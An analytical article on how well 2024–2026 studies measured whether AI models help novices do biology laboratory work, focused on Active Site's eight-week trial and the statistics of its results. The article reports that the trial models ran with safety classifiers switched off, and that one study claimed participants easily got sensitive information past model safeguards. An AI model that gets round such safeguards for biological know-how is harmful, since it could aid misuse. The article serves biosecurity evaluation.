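The company trials graded written protocols, much as RAND and OpenAI had graded plans and answers in 2024. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site instead had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks to test whether AI models helped them. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Novices with models completed the full set of core tasks slightly less often than those with only the internet, but did better on most of the individual tasks.

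### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials, and had to work out the methods themselves.

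Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for producing a virus. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three. This avoided a problem with OpenAI's 2024 study, which made dozens of comparisons without designating a main one. Staff checked each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from, so a long and confident answer from a chatbot could not improve a participant's result.

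| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
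| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

### Nine completions

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five with the internet alone and four with models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two groups, a difference that a trial of this size would detect nine times out of ten. Given the actual rates, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With five completions in the internet-only group, the model group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant difference.

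The researchers had expected most of the gain to come from molecular cloning, where they assumed models would raise success from 58.5% to 85.5%. Fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at cloning. For cell culture, they had assumed a rise of five percentage points, and the observed difference was almost fourteen.

The trial had only nine completions, too few to estimate the relative effect precisely. The models may have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The difference in percentage points is more informative. Its interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9, which excludes the 21.6-point gain that the researchers designed the trial to detect. It is fair to conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. But the models could still have added up to about seven successes per hundred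 people, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

The cell culture result was close to significant, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). This restriction excluded 21 people who had not succeeded and only four who had, two from each group. The test was one-sided, which is reasonable when the worry is that models help, but a two-sided test would have given p ≈ 0.05.

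Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes. They did not correct for the number of tests, reasoning that each task involves a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and even the result for regular attenders does not meet it. Still, the model group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (95% interval one to eleven days, p = 0.02). Together, these results are fairly good evidence that models helped with that task.

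### One abstract, two headlines

The abstract reports no significant difference in the main outcome or in any single task, but at the end it attributes "a modest performance benefit" to the models. An editor could quote it to support either "AI gives novices no significant help in the lab" or "AI gives novices a modest boost in the lab".

The evidence for a benefit comes mainly from analyses that Hong and colleagues added after seeing how few people had finished. They fitted a statistical model that treats the five tasks as related, so results from tasks that many people completed also inform the estimates for tasks that few completed. Using this model, they estimated that AI access multiplied success on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

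For the core sequence, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The better results on the other tasks raised the estimate above 1.

Hong and colleagues' unplanned pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability of any benefit on a typical task. That is roughly as strong as a one-sided p-value of 0.15, which is weak by the usual standard. Pooling is still a sensible way to use scarce data. They chose among four versions of the model by how well each predicted held-out results, and the other three gave similar pooled estimates.

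The interval for the observed ratio across the whole core sequence and the interval for the estimated ratio on one typical task happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62. The limit for one task does not apply to the whole sequence, because gains at successive tasks multiply. For example, a 1.42-fold gain at each of three independent tasks would almost triple the chance of completing all three.

Both 2024 studies left out confidence intervals, so publishing these limits was an improvement. Hong and colleagues used the limit for a typical task to argue that average uplift is "likely modest". But they had not specified the smallest uplift that would matter, so "modest" is no better defined than OpenAI's "mild". Anthropic has used a ratio of 2 as a warning level in its own trials with experts, and neither interval excludes that ratio.

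Hong and colleagues are also less careful in the paper's discussion section than in its results. They write that access to models "did not improve" completion of the core sequence, which treats a null result as proof of no benefit. They make the same mistake when they report that heavier users of the models "did not perform better" at cell culture and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a large benefit from heavier use or with some harm.

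### Twenty-one steps out of 22, or 16 out of 17

Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. The exception was the last step in molecular cloning, where the internet-only group did better. Active Site's own post about the trial gives the count as 16 of 17. The two figures probably agree, because the post seems to have left out the five steps of RNA quantification and counted only the 17 steps in the three core tasks.

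Either count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who finishes a task has passed all its earlier steps, so a few extra people who start a task and persist can put their group ahead at every step. If all 22 steps were independent and equally likely to favour either group, the chance of at least 21 favouring the model group would be about 1 in 180,000. But the steps belong to only four tasks, and the chance of four independent tasks all favouring the model group is 1 in 16. Treating the steps as independent would be similar to the mistake Gary Marcus made when he compared OpenAI's five tasks to five coins.

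The count also depends on which steps are listed. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered an intermediate milestone for each task. Ten people in each group reached the milestone for virus production, which was 13.0% of the slightly larger model group and 13.2% of the other group. The list of 22 steps uses an easier milestone instead.

A better analysis measured how far each person got in each task. It estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people progress. This supports a cautious claim that models gave people some help in getting further through the tasks.

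### How others described the result

In its post, Active Site first reported no statistically significant advantage, then described "a positive trend". It gave completion rates of 5% with models and 7% without, and a best estimate of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the pooled model, but most readers would take it as the uncertainty around the two percentages. Active Site omitted the observed interval, which is much wider. It did explain clearly that one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially, and its conclusion that there was probably no large effect is sound.

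Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discussed its lessons in an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He wrote that models showed "signs of helpfulness at individual steps" but had no significant effect on completing the core tasks. He thought the trial suggested that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. He also warned that trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment.

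Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so he proposed running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. He accepted the delay in getting results from large trials only for models whose developers can tighten safeguards afterwards, which excludes models with published weights. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he considered skilled staff harder to find than money. He also wanted companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

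Righetti stressed that the trial tested only one kind of threat, a novice learning laboratory work. Little uplift for novices does not show that the risk is low, because someone with partial training may know what to ask and recognise a wrong answer, and so may benefit from a model sooner than a novice would.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* takes its headline from a secondary outcome, and the headline omits the 55% of novices who succeeded without a model. A reader would naturally credit the models with the whole 69%, but the difference between the groups was about 14 points and not statistically significant. The article itself did report no significant improvement overall.

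*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but the estimate is for completing a whole task. The commentary does call the estimate "statistically uncertain", a caution that many summaries of the 2024 studies lacked.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, 77 people predicted them for the Forecasting Research Institute: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last two columns below are calculated from those medians.

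| | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

Parry and colleagues concluded that models "were less useful than expected". That is right in absolute terms, because the trial's interval excludes a gain of 15 percentage points, or even 8. But they illustrated it by comparing the forecast of 27% with the actual 5%, and part of that gap arose because novices without a model also did worse than expected.

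The virologists overestimated both success rates by more than anyone else, but their forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by only 1.3. That is the closest of the three ratios to the observed one, and it almost matches the pooled estimate of 1.32.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the trial's outcome. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had also seen each other's answers by then, which may have contributed to the changes. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would raise the probability to 0.7%. These are sensible reactions to a null result about one part of a long chain of events that could lead to an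 outbreak.

### A fourfold gain on a computer

Eight days after the Active Site paper, Zhang and colleagues published their study of computer-based tasks, with the very different headline that models made novices 4.16 times "more accurate". That number is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter critique, objected to coverage that led with the multiplier, because novices with models still got most answers wrong.

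The gain was still large and appeared on seven of eight sets of tasks. On one test of virology troubleshooting, average scores rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The exception was a long virology design exercise, on which people with models scored slightly lower (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suggested that models helped less there because all participants had received the key scientific paper. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

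Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts could not use models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The comparison may therefore favor the novices.

The study was also smaller and less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten people without science backgrounds did most of the question-and-answer tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 did the coding tasks. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few people found some of the test questions online.

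One of its claims about safeguards is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. In the body of the paper, the same 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty". A participant who wrote nothing about safeguards did not report that they were easy to overcome, and may never have met a refusal.

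The effect of models probably differed between the laboratory trial and the written-question study, whereas RAND's and OpenAI's 2024 results were too imprecise to show a disagreement. As an odds ratio, the trial's main result is 0.78, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.0. If models had the same true effect in the trial and the written-question study, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time. Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference most likely comes from the tasks. A model can answer a written question directly, but someone in a laboratory still has to recognise good advice and carry it out.

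An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States seemed to show the opposite. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet-only group had succeeded.

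On the first attempt, participants with ChatGPT succeeded three times as often as those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.26). The headline "ChatGPT triples success in the lab" would be accurate but would leave out that uncertainty. After the second attempt, the p-value was 0.5. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. They wrote that the results were "consistent with" uplift and that the study was too small for statistical significance. Both statements are correct, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

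### Wrong advice and newer models

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio re-examined the Active Site participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focused on molecular cloning, the task on which the original researchers had expected the most uplift. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the correct materials but only 12 had finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

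According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice about these choices. Requesting the correct materials is also one of the 22 steps in the original count, so participants could complete that step and still use the wrong materials.

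The 41% does not measure uplift, because it covers only the model group, and people who made the right choices may have been more capable to begin with. The title also presupposes that the models "didn't" help, although the trial's pooled estimate was positive. But the reanalysis suggests that the null result may not last. Developers can fix bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect that later trials could find more uplift.

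The reanalysis also bears on the dispute over how much tacit knowledge limits novices. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks and that only expert judgement takes years. The trial partly supports this claim, since more than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture without a teacher. It also shows that a whole sequence is much harder than one task, because about nine in ten of those who succeeded at cell culture did not complete the other two core tasks.

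Newer models have overtaken all the ones in the trial. By November 2026, OpenAI was comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which uses 100 routine problems in interpreting laboratory data. It tests models alone, with no comparison group of people using only the internet. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the eight-week trial with current models. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, barely more than the 6.6% who did so with only the internet in 2025.
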